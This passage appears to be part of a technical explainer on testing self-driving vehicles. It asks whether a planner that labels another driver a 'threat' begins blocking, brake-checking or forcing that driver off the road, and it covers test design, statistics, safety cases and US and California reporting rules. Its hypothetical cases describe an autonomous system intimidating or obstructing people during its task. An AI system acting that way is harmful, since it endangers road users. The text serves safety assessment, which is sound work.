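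Setting the probability that another driver is a threat to 100% tests whether the limits on the vehicle's actions depend on its confidence. If the vehicle behaves well at 60% but blocks the other driver's car at 100%, its design allows blocking above some confidence threshold when it should prohibit it entirely.

A design can fail the test because of a repeated label, even if the vehicle's driving doesn't change. If copies of one flag raise the estimate from 8.7% to 90%, as in the earlier example, the next encounter might lead to a police report.

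People may provoke driverless vehicles more once they can recognise them. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* describes a federal proposal to allow cyan lamps that show when a vehicle is driving itself. Maxim Vovenko, a public commenter, wrote that drivers who expect such a vehicle to avoid collisions may cut in front of it or brake-check it (brake suddenly to startle the driver behind). This is one person's prediction, but the behaviour is easy to simulate. A simulated driver cuts in 10 m ahead, brakes at 3 m/s², pulls away and waits, and does this five times. The vehicle should brake as much as each cut-in requires and then restore the gap. It fails the test if, by the fifth round, it is closing the gap to keep the driver out.

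### Why one self-driving vehicle isn't enough

A response that is harmless when one vehicle makes it can block the road when two make it together. Suppose a self-driving vehicle on a two-lane road labels a fast driver behind it as a threat and slows by 3 m/s so that the driver will overtake. If the second lane is empty, the driver overtakes. If another vehicle with the same software is alongside and also slows, the two vehicles block both lanes. The driver is still behind them, so both slow again.

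Neither vehicle has braked hard or come close to anyone, and each would pass a test that included only one self-driving vehicle. Waymo's robotaxis triggered each other's honking in a similar way.

Early road experience won't reveal much about how fleet vehicles together affect a driver, because few drivers will encounter several at once. If 1 car in 100 belongs to the fleet and cars mix at random, both cars ahead of a driver will be fleet vehicles in 1 case in 10,000. If 1 car in 5 belongs to the fleet, this rises to 1 case in 25. Assessors should therefore simulate the fleet at the size the operator plans to reach, and include clusters such as a queue outside a depot. Some simulations should also include other companies' vehicles, though those companies would have to share their software or a realistic imitation of it.

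### Why recorded traffic hides pushing

Developers often test new software on recordings of real traffic, in which the other cars repeat their original movements. Because the recorded drivers can't react to the self-driving vehicle, these tests can't show how hard the vehicle would have made them brake.

Suppose the self-driving vehicle, travelling at 20 m/s, moves in 10 m ahead of a recorded car doing 25 m/s. The recorded car keeps its speed and hits the vehicle two seconds later. A real driver would have braked, and the test should measure that braking. A simulated driver who takes a second to react has 5 m left and must brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid contact, which exceeds the 2 m/s² limit. An engineer may well discard the crash as a flaw in the recording, and would then lose the evidence of pushing.

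Tests that replay recorded traffic can also miss cases where the vehicle blocks another driver from changing lanes. A driver who stayed in lane in the recording will do the same in the replay, no matter how firmly the vehicle closes off the next lane.

The simulated drivers therefore have to react to the vehicle, and the assessor needs a different model of human behaviour from the planner's. If both models assume that people always give way, the planner will push other drivers to yield and the test will record this as smooth cooperation.

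Developers can still use recorded traffic to set realistic starting positions and to count how many ordinary drivers the classifier wrongly flags. It also suits the reaction question, which requires the other cars' paths to stay fixed.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose the vehicle interferes in a fraction p of encounters with a labelled driver. The probability of seeing no interference in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

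e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean encounters. If interference occurs once, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

| Rate to rule out | Encounters with no interference | Encounters with one case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high for a large fleet. The imaginary fleet described earlier flags about 24,500 drivers a day, so at that rate it would interfere with somebody every four days. To show that it interferes less than once a year, the developer would need about 27 million encounters without interference.

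The encounters must also be independent. A developer could take 1,000 scenes, run each 300 times with tiny changes and claim 300,000 encounters. If the variations of a scene nearly always have the same outcome, the runs provide little more evidence than 1,000 encounters would, and the bound is 3 in 1,000.

The scenes also have to match those the vehicle will meet on the road, in the same proportions. A separate search for the worst scenes is worth doing to find failures, but it does not measure how often they occur. If a failure leads to a fix, the count starts again at zero.

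### What simulation can and can't add

Simulation makes the paired test possible, since nobody can repeat a real encounter with only the label changed. It also puts no real drivers at risk, and it is fast. On 100 simulators running in real time, 300,000 encounters of 30 seconds each take about 25 hours.

But the 3 ÷ n bound applies only to the simulated world. Suppose that 1 real driver in 1,000 does something no simulated driver does, such as speeding up in anger whenever the vehicle slows, and that the vehicle interferes with every such driver. The true rate is then about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the upper bound of 1 in 100,000 calculated from 300,000 simulations without interference. Running more simulations wouldn't help, because none of them includes that kind of driver.

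A developer can reduce this gap by checking that simulated drivers brake about as hard and as late as people do in recordings of real drivers being cut off. On a test track, a professional driver can play the provoking driver against the real vehicle at low speed. A company can also run new software on a road vehicle without letting it steer, and log what the software would have done. This test has the same weakness as recorded traffic, because people react to how the vehicle actually drives, not to how the new software would have driven it.

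### Putting the results into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here the main claim might be that a threat label never leads to interference. Supporting claims would be that the checker doesn't receive the label, that the planner gets no reward for moving other drivers, and that the paired tests found no failures. Several standards bear on different parts of that argument:

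- UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, covers how to build and assess the safety case. It sets no pass mark for driving, so the developer has to defend its own limit on imposed braking. It also calls for indicators that reveal in service whether a claim is failing.
- ISO 21448 covers harm from a system in which nothing is broken but the design falls short. A planner that pushes a falsely labelled driver fits this description. The standard has engineers search for hazardous situations they don't yet know about, and injecting labels is one way to search.
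- ISO 34502 provides a framework for choosing test scenarios from foreseeable disturbances, such as another car cutting in. Most of these concern what other people do to the vehicle, so a developer has to add scenes in which the vehicle disturbs them.

Under UN Regulation No. 185, authorities will audit how the manufacturer manages safety, assess its safety case, and test the vehicle. An auditor could choose some pairs at random and have the developer rerun them.

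California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* already requires applicants for a deployment permit to describe a safety case covering functional safety, the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that developers must state which standards and methods they used because no single overarching standard exists. They must also describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but they don't have to submit all the evidence because it can be highly technical and extensive.

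Asking for a description is a sensible way to keep the paperwork manageable, but the description can leave out what matters most. "We tested threat labels in 300,000 scenes" would sound convincing even if the other cars were recordings, which can't react to the vehicle being tested. A reviewer should find out whether the other drivers could react, how many scenes were independent and who set the limits. The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts.

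Federal tests are further off. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating self-driving vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The agency now plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes these tests as "objective, practicable, and repeatable". A paired-scene test could meet that description because it compares measured braking and gaps, and anyone with the saved scene can repeat it.

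### What the vehicle should log

Once vehicles are in service, the operator has to check whether the safety case still holds. For each encounter with a labelled driver, the log should contain:

- when the label started and ended, its probability and where it came from
- the path the planner chose and any paths the checker rejected
- the movements of nearby road users, from 30 seconds before the vehicle's response to 30 seconds after it
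- the imposed braking, blocked exits, warnings and reports
- the software version

California requires a recorder that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and companies must keep the data for three years. A recorder that saves data only after collisions would miss a driver who swerves onto the verge and hits nothing. The operator should also save a recording whenever another driver brakes hard or leaves their lane within a few seconds of the vehicle's manoeuvre, whether or not the vehicle had labelled that driver a threat.

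To measure the label's effect, an engineer can load an encounter from these logs into the simulator and run it with the label removed, which turns a real event into a new paired scene. Comparing labelled and unlabelled drivers in the logs won't show that effect, because dangerous drivers brake and swerve more whether or not they are labelled. The simulation needs only the cars' movements, so the operator can delete faces and licence plates.

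### Would anyone report a driver forced off the road?

In the United States, federal crash data may omit a driver whom a robotaxi forces off course. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report crashes, but it counts an event as a crash only if a physical impact results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A robotaxi counts as involved if its steering or braking contributes to another car's impact with a barrier, even if the robotaxi itself hits nothing.

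The table assumes that the company knows about the incident and that the system was engaged within 30 seconds before it.

| What happens to the other driver | Federal report |
| --- | --- |
| Hits a barrier and goes to hospital | Within five days |
| Hits a barrier, with $3,000 of damage but no injury, airbag deployment or tow | By the 15th of the next month |
| Scrapes a barrier, with $500 of damage | None |
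| Swerves onto the verge and damages nothing | None |
| Brakes hard and stays in lane | None |

The company doesn't have to report the third case because crashes with damage of up to $1,000 count only if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved. It has to report the first two only if it learns of them. An unverified allegation is enough, but the company has no duty to report a crash that the robotaxi didn't detect and nobody complained about.

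NHTSA considered wider reporting in 2026 but kept the order as it was, saying that reports of near misses without physical impact would increase the burden on companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). It already expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems. The concern is reasonable, since a rule covering every close encounter would produce more reports than the agency could handle. A narrower rule could cover only cases where a driver leaves their lane or the road in response to a robotaxi's manoeuvre. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which may give supporters of such a rule another chance to propose it. Meanwhile, the agency can investigate incidents without a crash if it learns of them from complaints or the press.

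California collects more, but mostly about the robotaxi's own behaviour. California DMV rules require companies with testing permits to report when a vehicle brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A robotaxi that brakes at 4.5 m/s² to scare a tailgater stays below the braking threshold, and one that forces a driver onto the verge by moving sideways may not brake at all. Even a report of harder braking gives only the type of object that triggered it, its distance and the closing speed, so "Another vehicle, 5 m" could mean a car that cut in or a tailgater.

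The state's regular reports on deployed vehicles cover collisions, mileage, system failures and immobilisations. In the immobilisation report, the company must state whether several of its vehicles were blocking a lane within 50 m of each other. The report would therefore include a group of stalled robotaxis but not two that keep moving slowly side by side.

The California DMV is more likely to learn of a no-contact incident from a witness. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving vehicle apparently break a traffic law, and the company must pass that notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The DMV can also act on a credible report from the public, such as a driver's dashcam video. It can then require the company to identify every similar incident and provide video, the software version and an account of what contributed to it, but a company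 that saved data only from collisions would have very little to provide.
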